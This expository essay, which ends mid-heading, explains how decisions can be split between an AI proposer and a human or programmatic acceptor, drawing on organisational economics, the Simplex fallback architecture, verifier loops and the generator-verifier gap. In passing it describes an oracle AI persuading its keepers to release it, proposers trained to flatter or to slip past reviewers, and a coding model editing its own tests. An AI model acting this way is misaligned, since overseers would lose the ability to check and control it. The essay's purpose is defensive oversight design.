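# Separating proposal generation from acceptance authority in AI-assisted decisions

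## Proposing, accepting and the reasons for separating them

Separating proposal generation from acceptance authority means that one party produces the options in a decision and another has the right to accept one. The practice is old. For example, a minister drafts a bill and parliament votes on it, or a division head proposes a factory and the board approves the money. Organisations that use artificial intelligence in decisions often divide the work in the same way. A model writes, filters or ranks the options, and a person or a separate program decides whether any of them takes effect.

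The *proposer* is the model that generates, filters or ranks the options. The *acceptor* is the person or program that must approve a proposal before it takes effect, and the *acceptance right* is the right to approve or reject it with binding effect. A *verifier* is anything that checks a proposal, such as a proof checker, a test, another model or a person. Some verifiers hold the acceptance right, while others only report to the acceptor.

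### A shortlist and a patch

Suppose a company advertises a job and 200 people apply. A model reads all the applications, ranks ten of them and passes those to a manager, who interviews and hires one. Those ten names are the *shortlist*, the part of the option set that the proposer lets the acceptor see. If the manager turns down all ten, the post stays empty for a while, the company advertises again, or the manager reads the other 190 applications. The *fallback* is whatever happens after the acceptor refuses everything on the shortlist, and it strongly affects how free the manager is to refuse. For example, a manager who will lose the budget for the post at the end of the month would find it hard to turn down all ten.

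A software team might give its bug reports to a model, which writes a patch, a proposed change to the program's code. Automated tests run against the patch, and if it passes, a human reviewer reads it and either merges or refuses it. The tests and the reviewer are both verifiers because either can block the patch, but only the reviewer can merge it, so the reviewer is the acceptor. The fallback is the old code, which still has the bug.

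The two cases differ in important ways. The reviewer can run the patched program this afternoon and watch what it does, while the manager needs about a year to find out whether the hire was good and never finds out how the other 199 candidates would have done.

### Four steps of a decision

The standard account of this division comes from the economics of organisations. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain why so many organisations survive in which the people who take the important decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. They split a decision into four steps:

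- initiation, the generation of proposals for using resources and structuring contracts;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals to implement;
- implementation, the execution of the ratified proposals;
- monitoring, the measurement of how well the decision makers performed, and the rewards that follow.

Organisations usually give initiation and implementation to the same people, so Fama and Jensen group the two as "decision management". They group ratification and monitoring as "decision control". In the hiring case, the model initiates by drawing up the shortlist, the manager ratifies by choosing, and the personnel department implements by sending a contract. Somebody should also monitor by checking how the hires worked out, a step companies easily forget.

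Their argument for separating management and control starts from the cost of contracts. Nobody can write and enforce a contract that covers everything an employee might do. A manager who initiates and carries out decisions with other people's money therefore has some room to serve his own interests at the expense of the *residual claimants*, the people who get whatever is left once the organisation has paid everyone else (shareholders, in a large company). In a large organisation, the residual claimants can't solve this by making the decisions themselves, because the knowledge needed for good proposals is spread among many people and is expensive to pass on. So the organisation lets the people with that knowledge propose decisions and has others ratify and monitor them. One person may still initiate some decisions and ratify others, as long as nobody has exclusive rights of management and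 control over the same decision.

Fama and Jensen thought that when one or two people have the relevant knowledge, it is more efficient to let them both propose and decide, and to protect everyone else by making those same people the owners. A shopkeeper who orders stock with her own money, for example, does not need a board to approve the order. Yet they expected even a small, simple nonprofit to separate the functions because its managers spend other people's money, so the need for separation depends more on who bears the consequences than on the organisation's size.

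A model bears none of them, so by this reasoning it is a clear case of a party that may initiate but should not ratify decisions. The theory also explains why anyone would want the model to initiate. It has gone through all 200 applications, which would take the manager a week.

That second point also has a drawback, because the manager who ratifies now depends on the proposer for information. Corporate boards have the same problem. Fama and Jensen observed that the most influential directors are generally the company's own managers, because they know the business, and found it natural for those managers to nominate the outside directors when the control system works well. This didn't worry them much, chiefly because if the board fails shareholders, a rival team of managers can take control by buying up the shares or winning the shareholders' votes. A board also hears about the top managers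 from one another and from lower-level staff, and outside directors have reputations to lose. A hiring manager with one model and one list has no second source of information unless somebody builds one.

Fama and Jensen support their theory by pointing out that large corporations, big professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits all separate the functions in much the same way. They infer that the arrangement must be worthwhile, but they do not count how many bad proposals boards have stopped. Organisations might also keep a ratifying board because the law requires one or because it reassures investors.

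### The two-person rule in banks

Banking has a blunter version, known as the four-eyes principle or the two-person rule. According to *Four eyes*, a reference page on the Association of Corporate Treasurers' ACT Wiki, no employee should be able both to commit and to conceal a fraud or error in the ordinary course of work. The front office makes deals, the back office settles the money, and neither does the other's job.

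Regulators came to the principle of separating duties through losses. The Basel Committee's *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a draft by the international committee of bank supervisors, reported that supervisors who review major losses from poor controls typically find inadequate separation of duties among the main causes. It warned, for example, against letting one person both approve and make a payment, or both assess a borrower's loan documents and monitor the borrower afterwards. Some regulators write the principle into their rulebooks. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework*, for instance, requires cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures.

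Fama and Jensen let the same people initiate and implement a decision. Banks often separate these steps as well, so the dealer who starts a trade does not settle it. The rule is meant to prevent concealment, since a person who controls both a transaction and its record can hide nearly anything. A coding model that writes a patch and can also edit the tests for it is in roughly the same position as a trader who settles his own deals.

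### Why apply the division to AI

One reason to separate proposing from accepting is that checking may be easier than producing. Solving a hard scientific problem requires searching through possible approaches, while evaluating a solution requires looking at only one attempt. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies this intuition to checking itself. Finding an error in a long solution is also a search, but checking one alleged error is a narrow task, so the paper's system has one component that proposes errors and another that validates them. The difference between how well someone can check a task and how well they can do it is called the *generator-verifier gap*, and its measured size varies considerably between tasks.

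The best case is a *sound verifier*, one that never passes a proposal that breaks the stated requirement. For that requirement, it then hardly matters how the proposer arrived at the proposal. If the requirement is that a program work correctly, the tests in the software example are not a sound verifier, because they try only some of the possible inputs. In hiring, how much work checking takes depends on what the manager wants to confirm. A phone call can confirm that an applicant holds a nursing licence, but confirming that these are the ten best of 200 applicants means reading the other 190 applications, which is the work the company gave the model.

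A veto also limits the harm from bad proposals. Suppose one patch in ten would do damage and the reviewer catches four out of five of those. Then two patches in a hundred get through and do damage, compared with ten without review. The reviewer also rejects some good patches by mistake, but these mistakes cannot add a harmful patch that the model never wrote.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) applies this idea to language models that judge evidence for and against a claim. Such a judge can detect that the evidence conflicts and still return a one-sided verdict because it has been instructed to give one. The paper's "separation principle" is that one component should produce a verdict and another should authorise it. In the paper's demonstration, a small controller can pass or downgrade the judge's verdict but cannot issue a one-sided verdict itself. At a given confidence threshold, the controller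 therefore cannot add to the one-sided verdicts the system commits to, and any gain in accuracy has to come from correctly choosing which ones to block.

The arithmetic about patches assumes that harmful patches stay as easy to catch as they were when someone measured the reviewer's record, which may not hold. If developers train a proposer to win approval, its bad proposals will tend to be the kind that reviewers miss. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI without goals of its own, makes the general point that training a model to please people amounts to training it to "care" about the effects of its own outputs, with flattery as one result. A veto also does nothing about omissions, since a manager who can refuse every name on a list still doesn't see the names left off it.

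The remaining reason is responsibility. Firing a model does not penalize it, and a rejected applicant cannot sue it. The acceptance right keeps the decision with someone who can answer for it. Fama and Jensen's argument suggests that the acceptor should also have something at stake. The manager has to work with the new hire every day, and the reviewer may be called at night if the patch brings the service down. An acceptor who takes the blame but has neither the time nor the information to check anything gives the company little protection against bad decisions.

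### Oracles and tools

People working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, reached a similar division because they were worried about systems far more capable than any person. One early proposal was the *oracle*, an AI shut off from the world except that it answers questions. But answers also affect the world, and a sufficiently capable oracle might persuade its keepers to let it out.

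In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for a milder approach modelled on Google Maps. In his argument, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, the program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described a "tool" as software that calculates which action would score highest and summarises the calculation for a person. An "agent" makes the same calculation but executes the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the second. He distinguished a tool from an oracle, which people usually pictured as a scheming agent in a box. He thought a tool has no wants, so there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

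Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky was criticising, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He wrote that the true explanation for why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a search tree with billions of positions. If a planning system explained why a certain DNA sequence would yield a protein that cures cancer, people would have to take the answer on faith. Requiring the plan to be understandable creates a further problem, he argued, because the program must then select explanations by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky had also tried to define what anyone gains when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI, and admitted that he had not got far in stating it precisely.

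His protein example is weaker than it seems, because a laboratory can make and test the protein without understanding how the program found it. Similarly, a person who cannot follow a plan may still have a way to check parts of it. But he was right that displaying an option is also an action that affects the person who reads it. Karnofsky's confidence is better justified for route planning than for a chatbot whose training rewarded answers that people liked. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern lists other ways a system that only gives answers can go wrong, such as by manipulating users into asking easy and useless questions.

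Later designs spread the roles across several systems. In Eric Drexler's "open agency" model, generative models produce many different plans, independent critics help people select among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps. Most plans are rejected by design. Drexler stresses that this is a division of roles and that very capable models could fill any of them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that models the world without pursuing goals in it. It could help researchers and serve as a guardrail on AI agents. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that the world is demanding and building agents, and offered the guardrail as the near-term use. It would estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, so that the system can stop it. This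 reverses Karnofsky's arrangement, since the agent now proposes actions and the AI without goals checks them.

### Who decides, if the model picks the options?

A good objection to all of this is that whoever controls the options may control the outcome. In the hiring case, the model cuts 200 applicants to ten, a factor of twenty, and the manager cuts ten to one, a factor of ten. By that crude count, the model does more of the choosing than the manager. The count overstates the model's influence if most of the 190 rejected applicants plainly lacked the qualifications and the manager would have dropped them too, but understates it if the manager mostly hires whoever the model ranks first.

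*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. A person can have the first without the second when they know much less than the person making the suggestion, since a poorly informed boss often does best to rubber-stamp it. The objection is that the model may have real authority over the hire even though the manager always keeps formal authority.

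Two habits of human acceptors make this more likely. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. The *position effect* is the tendency to choose an option more often because of its place in a list, regardless of its merits. Even a conscientious manager could hire the first candidate listed more often than the applications warrant.

The simplest number to collect is the *override rate*, the share of proposals or recommendations that the acceptor refuses or changes. It is hard to interpret alone, because a manager who never overrides the model may have an excellent model or may have stopped reading its recommendations. The *flip rate* measures the proposer's influence more directly. It is how much more often acceptors choose an option when the proposer favours it than when the proposer favours the alternative. Suppose a company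 shows the same two finalists to many managers and decides at random which of them the model appears to recommend. If 60% of the managers hire Ms A when the model recommends her, and 35% do when it recommends her rival, the flip rate is 25 percentage points.

The strength of the objection depends partly on whether the acceptor can add an option. A reviewer who dislikes a patch can reject it and write another. A hiring manager can't add a new applicant, but she can read applications left off the shortlist, and the company can record how often managers do this.

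## Dividing the decision and making the division hold

Fama and Jensen's four steps are too coarse for setting up a decision that involves a model. Their "initiation" covers everything before a proposal reaches the person who ratifies it, and a model does most of its work there. It helps to split initiation into framing the question, setting criteria, generating options, filtering them and ranking them. Accepting, carrying out and monitoring bring the total to eight steps. Each step needs a named holder, the person or program that can change the outcome at that point. The table gives one reasonable assignment of holders for the hiring manager and the software team.

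| Step | Hiring from a shortlist | Accepting a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | The manager decides which job to fill, and whether to fill it at all | The team decides which bug to fix |
| Setting criteria | The manager writes the requirements and how much each one counts | The team writes a test that fails because of the bug, and lists what a patch must not touch |
| Generating | The applicants apply | The model writes one or more patches |
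| Filtering | The model removes applicants under rules the manager has approved | The tests remove patches that fail |
| Ranking | The model orders the remaining applicants | The model orders the surviving patches, if there are several |
| Accepting | The manager chooses or refuses | The reviewer merges or refuses |
| Carrying out | The personnel department sends the contract | The release system installs the version the reviewer approved |
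| Monitoring | The personnel department follows up the hires and rereads some rejected applications | An engineer other than the reviewer tracks faults caused by accepted patches |

In the hiring case the model generates nothing. The applicants supply the options, and the model's entire contribution is to remove and order them.

A company that already has such an arrangement can apply the table to a past decision and ask, for each row, who could have changed the result. If nobody can say who decided that applicants needed five years' experience, the manager does not control the criteria, even if the written procedure assigns them to her.

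### Criteria and filtering

Setting criteria and filtering are the steps organisations most easily hand over without noticing. Suppose the manager asks for experience and good communication but doesn't state how much each counts. A model that has to rank 200 people must then choose the weights itself. Say it gives Ms A 9 for experience and 5 for communication, and Mr B 6 and 9. With equal weights, Mr B leads by 7.5 to 7. If experience counts double, Ms A leads by 7.7 to 7. The manager sees an ordered list, which doesn't show that the model chose the weights.

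A software team that lets the model write the tests for the model's own patch hands over its criteria for accepting the patch. The team can easily miss this because it ends up with more tests than before.

Filtering goes unnoticed because the acceptor never sees the rejected options. This happens with patches as well as applicants. A coding model may try a dozen fixes and submit one, leaving the reviewer to accept or reject it after the model has chosen between approaches. A team that cares about that choice can require two patches that work in different ways.

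Taking the arithmetic away from the model helps somewhat. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) describes RouteCast, which ranks business strategies proposed by models. Fixed code computes each total from set weights and ignores any total the model outputs. Models still influence the ranking because, as Manchuliantsau acknowledges, they classify and extract some of the inputs. In a retrospective test on 21 start-ups, RouteCast ranked a later success above a later failure about 76% of the time, compared with 68% for a language model judging the companies with their names removed. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. A stronger reason to fix the weights is that the manager can see them and object to them.

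### A generator with a binding checker

The simplest design puts a program with a veto behind the model. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a loop in which a large language model (LLM) guesses plans and outside programs called critics test them. In the version that Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested on travel and scheduling problems, the loop runs as follows:

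1. A program turns the problem into a prompt, and the model returns a candidate plan.
2. A format critic checks that other programs can read the plan.
3. Constraint critics check its content, for example whether the flights exist and the traveller is in the right city on the right day.
4. If any critic objects, a controller merges the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again.
5. If every critic approves, the system outputs the plan. After ten rounds without approval, it stops.

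Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish hard critics, which check correctness and must all approve a plan, from soft critics, which judge matters such as style and may be language models. The hard critics act as sound verifiers, but the system depends on the model to find a plan. People help build the critics once per domain and help complete the specification once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the loop that generates and checks plans because prompting by hand takes too much time and a person who keeps nudging the model may end up supplying the answer.

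The loop raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, from 8.3% to 23.9% on 180 travel-planning queries, and from 3.4% to 40% on a separate trip-planning test with 1,600 problems. Part of the gain comes from having ten attempts instead of one, though extra attempts only help if something can recognise a good one. The critics were the benchmarks' own grading code, so the system had access to the exact standard used to score it, which few real decisions offer. About three-quarters of the travel queries still ended without an acceptable plan, so users would have needed a fallback most of the time.

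The title's claim that language models can't plan was based on GPT-4-generation models and is now out of date. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was a step forward in planning but still failed on harder problems and often produced incoherent plans for unsolvable ones. Adding an outside verifier again improved results. A stronger proposer needs fewer rounds, but the critics still have to provide the guarantee.

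The design has a gap at the step where the criteria are set. Kambhampati and colleagues let the model help complete the specification and list the critics a problem needs, with light human supervision. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write the critics' code, which worked as well as the original code after small repairs. This saves a lot of labour, but a model that writes both the plan and the critics controls most of the decision unless somebody reads the critics carefully.

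### A trusted fallback

Engineers who build aircraft and other machines have been using components they can't verify for longer. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller runs the machine, and a simple, trusted controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

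Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorter they can't verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast sorter rearrange the list but block it from adding, deleting or altering items. When it finishes, a verified checker goes through the list once to confirm the order. If the order is wrong, or the fast sorter exceeds a time limit, the slow sorter sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast sorter does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if the fast sorter were a human. Without the block on deleting items, the fast sorter could return an empty list, and the checker would accept it because it checks only the order.

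A monitor for a moving machine often can't tell whether a command is correct, but it can make a weaker check, whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after the command. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region, which contains states without a collision or other disaster, from the smaller recovery region, which contains states from which the trusted controller can always keep the machine safe. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but will. With speed *v*, maximum braking *a* and distance *d* to the wall, the car can still stop in time only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. At 100 miles per hour and braking of 8 metres per second squared, stopping takes about 125 metres. If the monitor intervenes when the car is closer than that,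 the fallback can't prevent the crash.

The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, in which the untrusted controller is the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. The system predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. A verifier that people can switch off has to be right often enough that they leave it on. Pilots can switch this one off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

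A software team can copy the design closely. It installs the accepted patch on a few servers, watches the error rate and automatically restores the old version if errors rise. The team also has to decide who or what can reinstate the patch after that. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if the backup stays in control until some separate condition is met, such as a person's approval. Latching is usually better for a patch, because otherwise the faulty version could return as soon as the errors stop. The team must also refuse, or handle separately, any patch that converts stored data into a form the old code can't read, because the old version can't serve as a fallback once such a patch has run. Hiring has no fallback as good. A probation period lets the company end a bad hire, but by then the other finalists may have taken other jobs.

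Several groups have begun to apply this tradition to language models. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for industrial advice, the model proposes an action and an independent evaluator reports the first requirement it fails. The benchmark does not protect a running plant. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) observes that current systems typically have layers of safety checks but no verified fallback or formal conditions for switching to it. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), how to carry the method over is an open question, because the older methods were designed for broken hardware or logic errors, while language models fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols. Checking the fallback during operation as well may be a partial answer. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) does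 this, so engineers do not have to verify the fallback controller in advance.

### Many proposers, separate evaluators and a human choice

Drexler's open agency model spreads the eight steps most widely. It separates planning, criticism and execution, leaves people to state the goal and set limits on time and money, and adds independent monitors whose reports let people revise the plan as work proceeds. A poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection, which gives the acceptor an easy first filter.

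Drexler thinks the model suits work such as building a factory or developing a drug, where people already separate planning, management and auditing. For driving a car or playing a board game, which require decisions every second or so, he considers a single agent efficient and often harmless. He argues that organisations already work this way and that the disadvantages of merging the roles would outweigh the benefits, but he gives no experimental results. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the researcher known as davidad, develops a related proposal, which he later replaced with a programme called Safeguarded AI.

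A company could apply part of this idea to hiring by having two different models draw up shortlists from the same 200 applications, which would cost very little compared with a bad hire. The manager could then look at the candidates who appear on only one list to see where the choice of model made a difference.

### A person choosing from a model's options

In the simplest design, a person asks for options, and a single model generates or collects them, discards most, ranks the rest and displays a few. The person picks one. There is no separate evaluator, and the person often has no information about the options except what the model displays.

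This is the hiring manager's situation, and it gives the proposer the most discretion of the four designs. It can still work well when the person knows the subject and can easily look elsewhere. Someone choosing a restaurant from a model's list of five loses little if the list omits the best one. The manager has more at stake and knows less about what is missing, so she needs some of the protections that the other designs include.

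### What makes the division real

All four designs nominally separate proposing from accepting. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) sets out four conditions that a check on an AI agent must meet to count as verification. The verdict must come from a component other than the one that did the work, and it must be binding. Each verifier must check the work against one level of the specification, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. Retries must be limited, and when they run out, the system must decline and name the level that failed. These conditions cover much of what a real division needs, but what information the acceptor has and who controls the criteria need to be considered separately.

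A component can be separate in name only. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, the language models acting as judges were copies of the model they judged and were given the same evidence. Afoud and Wu concede that this satisfied their first condition "in letter" while violating it "in spirit". A manager who asks the ranking model whether its ranking is fair has the same problem.

A refusal is binding only if it stops the proposal. Advice can be valuable without doing this. *SkillSentry* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a layer that monitors and guides coding agents as they work, which raised their task success by 24.1% on average, but guiding an agent does not by itself give the layer the acceptance right. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual work without experiments, lists what a binding rule assumes in software: an enforcement point sits on every path by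 which the model could act, the keys that sign approvals have not been stolen, and the action carried out is identical to the one approved. The last condition is easy to violate, for example by letting a model add a change to a patch after the reviewer has approved it.

The acceptor also needs information that the proposer did not write. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary of its patch has not checked the patch itself. Running the program or reading the changed lines gives her independent evidence, as an interview does for the manager. In the full VReAct design, judges see a piece of work and the specification it should meet, but never the transcript of the model's reasoning. This keeps the model's justification from influencing their verdict.

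Control of the criteria means that the proposer can't change the standard it has to meet. Sha requires that faults in the complex component be unable to corrupt the simple one or the software around it. Similarly, a coding model must not have write access to the tests that determine whether its patch is accepted. Models may still draft criteria. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, would let them write specifications for vehicles and robots but not validate them. Someone or something else has to check that a draft is consistent, that a system could satisfy it, and that each part traces back to an actual requirement. The manager can do a small version of this by approving the weights before the model reads any applications.

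Finally, the person with authority to accept a proposal needs a tolerable alternative to accepting it, and must decide while that alternative is still available. A hiring manager whose budget is about to lapse needs the shortlist early enough to advertise again if she rejects it. A bad alternative also weakens her bargaining position long before the deadline.

Afoud and Wu's example of a software repair illustrates most of these conditions. Users report that timestamps lose their time zone. The model receives one edit at a time, with the tests for that edit. Programs first check that the edit applies and passes its own tests, then run the rest of the test suite, which might show that the repair breaks three features that relied on the old format. Since each edit was fine alone, that failure sends the work back to the planning stage. The last step runs the original failing test and checks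 whether the patch fixes the problem or merely passes the test. If the same check rejects an edit three times, the run stops with a stated reason and keeps the work already accepted.

### What the VReAct pilot tested

The pilot tested question answering, not software repair. Afoud and Wu gave a small model (8 billion parameters) five questions, each of which required combining four facts from a set of paragraphs. They compared five versions of an agent over 47 runs. The plain agent used the common ReAct loop, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it stops on its own.

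The two versions without verification, one plain and one with a planning step, answered none of their ten scoreable questions. Both kept searching until they reached a 12-step limit. When Afoud and Wu removed the limit, both versions continued until the company hosting the model cut them off. A version with simple programmed checks and no planner answered eight of ten and declined the other two. Its second round of runs reproduced the first exactly, so the result amounts to four questions out of five. Adding a planner to the checked version cut the score to one in ten, apparently because early mistakes carried through the plan and the pilot had no verifier for the plan as a whole.

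Programmed checks produced eight of the nine corrections, and the model judges produced one. The judge that reviewed plans rejected all five it saw because they didn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan could do. The judges' only useful catch was an answer that was just a blank placeholder, which Afoud and Wu could afterwards detect with three lines of code. They suggest running a judge during development and turning whatever it repeatedly catches into a programmed check.

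The result is limited evidence about checking itself, because the verified versions also had controls on the loop. One control blocked repeats of an identical search, and it alone might have prevented the endless runs. No version gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot couldn't show whether verifiers catch such answers. It does show that an agent with checks and loop controls can stop and give a reason, which is modest but useful to anyone arranging a fallback.

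### Is splitting the roles worth it?

Armesto and Kolb (2026) are more sceptical. In *Coupled Control, Structured Memory, and Verifiable Action in Agentic AI*, they draw hypotheses about AI agents from research on how squirrels leap, store nuts and hide them from rivals. They treat the division into proposer, executor, checker and adversary as a conjecture with weaker support than their other hypotheses. Different agents can share a blind spot, collude or make the same mistake about what the user wants. If the roles don't differ in timescale, information or the work of checking, Armesto and Kolb expect that splitting them may only add overhead and delay.

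*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating a component in a machine gives little protection against a design fault that all the copies share. Simplex therefore pairs different kinds of controller. The Boeing 777, for example, backs up its sophisticated flight software with control laws originally developed for the 747.

The objection is much weaker against a checker like Sha's, which is correct for any sorter, so shared errors don't affect it, though people can still write the wrong requirement. It applies fully to model judges and to human reviewers who learn about a proposal mainly from the model that made it. For these checkers, what matters is the share of this particular proposer's bad proposals that they miss. In the earlier example, a reviewer who missed a fifth of harmful patches let two patches in a hundred do damage. If she misses three-fifths of the harmful patches this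 model writes, six in a hundred do damage.

Armesto and Kolb report their own figures from three software projects. Before review, work by agents with a structured memory of the project had about 4.3 issues per 100 tasks. After a human engineer and a review agent examined each change, 2.1 remained. The review roughly halved the number of issues, but nobody tried the same review with the original agent checking its own work. The figures therefore support reviewing the work, but they don't show whether someone other than the original agent has to do it.

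To settle the question, Armesto and Kolb propose comparing split roles with a single agent and with split roles that share the same incentives. The experiments would vary how much the checker covers and whether the agents share a memory. Researchers would count silent failures (wrong results that nothing flags), errors common to proposer and checker, the effort spent on repairs and the computing used. The conjecture would lose support if a single agent did as well, or if splitting helped only with an unrealistically strong checker that nobody could game. A software team can run a small version by mixing harmful patches from its own model with harmful patches from people and other models, matched for difficulty, and comparing how often the reviewer misses each kind. If she misses many more of the model's, she shares its blind spots, and the team should change what she sees or choose a different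 reviewer.

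## Testing whether proposals are easier to check than to produce

Splitting a decision between a proposer and an acceptor helps only if the acceptor can tell good proposals from bad ones without redoing the proposer's work. A company can measure whether this is true of its own task before it relies on the split. The research can be confusing, because people use "generator-verifier gap" for three different quantities:

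- the *cost gap*, how much less it costs to check a proposal than to produce one;
- the *checking gain*, how much more often the output is right once a checker has thrown out the proposals it rejects;
- the *selection gap*, how often a model produces a right answer among several attempts and the checker fails to pick it.

A large cost gap or checking gain is good for the acceptor, but a large selection gap means that good proposals are being produced and not accepted.

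### The cost gap

Solving a sudoku can take half an hour, but checking a finished one takes about a minute, because it only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Sudoku belongs to NP, a large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check reasonably quickly even when the problems are large. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, anyone with a checker can also produce solutions, though slowly, by proposing candidates and testing each one. The extra time needed to produce a solution is therefore the time spent searching. For example, testing one combination on a four-digit bicycle lock takes a second, but opening the lock by trial can take 10,000 tests. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can always avoid such a search.

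The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that this asymmetry largely determines what AI will learn to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. More exactly, he thinks it depends on five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
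- the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- it is easy to rank solutions by how good they are.

Wei also gives examples where checking takes about as long as producing, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

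How much easier a proposal is to check than to produce depends on which requirement someone is checking. A software reviewer might need five minutes to see that a patch removes the reported bug and two days to satisfy herself that it breaks nothing else. This makes one of Wei's examples less convincing. He says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, though a team of engineers needs years to build it. A layperson can verify the parts she sees, but clicking through the pages wouldn't reveal that the site stores its passwords unprotected.

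Organisations can make proposals easier to check by doing some of the checking work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a maths competition and a good set of test cases for a programming problem. A team that spends an hour writing a test before it asks for patches can then use the same test to check a dozen patches in minutes.

### The checking gain

A cheap check is no use if the checker gets it wrong. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a language model's answers improve when a model checks them. Suppose the generator gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *f*(*y* | *x*). A verifier gives the answer a score *s*(*x*, *y*), and a function *w* turns the score into a weight of zero or more. The reweighted probability of the answer is

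*f*′(*y* | *x*) = *f*(*y* | *x*) · *w*(*s*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of *f* · *w* over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. If *J* is the average quality of the answers, such as the share that are right, the gap is *J*(*f*′) − *J*(*f*). In the simplest version, *w* is 1 when the score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, which amounts to discarding the rejected answers and picking one of the rest at random.

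In their example, the question is how much someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The model gives five answers, of which three are right ($10), so its accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts two of the right answers and one wrong one, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points. The verifier raised accuracy even though it misjudged two of the five answers. In general, the gap is positive as long as right answers tend to get higher weights than wrong ones.

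On real tasks, the gain from self-checking varied greatly. Four Qwen2 models answered between 7% and 41% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and having each model check its own answers never raised accuracy by as much as one point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the relevant fact or didn't, so checking gives it little new information. On 288 small sudoku puzzles, checking raised the largest model's accuracy by 17 points, from 9%, while the smaller models gained practically nothing. The largest model has 72 billion parameters. A short program could check these puzzles perfectly, so even when checking takes far less computation than solving, a particular model may not be able to do it.

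The gain also depended on which model checked which. On school maths problems, the 72-billion-parameter model added 21.6 points to the accuracy of a half-billion-parameter model, but only 2.3 points to its own. When the small model checked the large one, accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point. But Song and colleagues also think larger models' mistakes are harder to detect.

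In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on nine benchmarks with 37 models, including newer ones trained to reason at length. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Calculating it takes only one round of checking, and it predicted fairly well how much accuracy rose when the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer.

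Models gained least from checking their own work and most from a checker in a different model family. The newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, probably because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's answers were more similar to their own. This supports the worry that a proposer and a checker can share blind spots, and it gives companies a reason to use a checker from a different developer.

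### The selection gap

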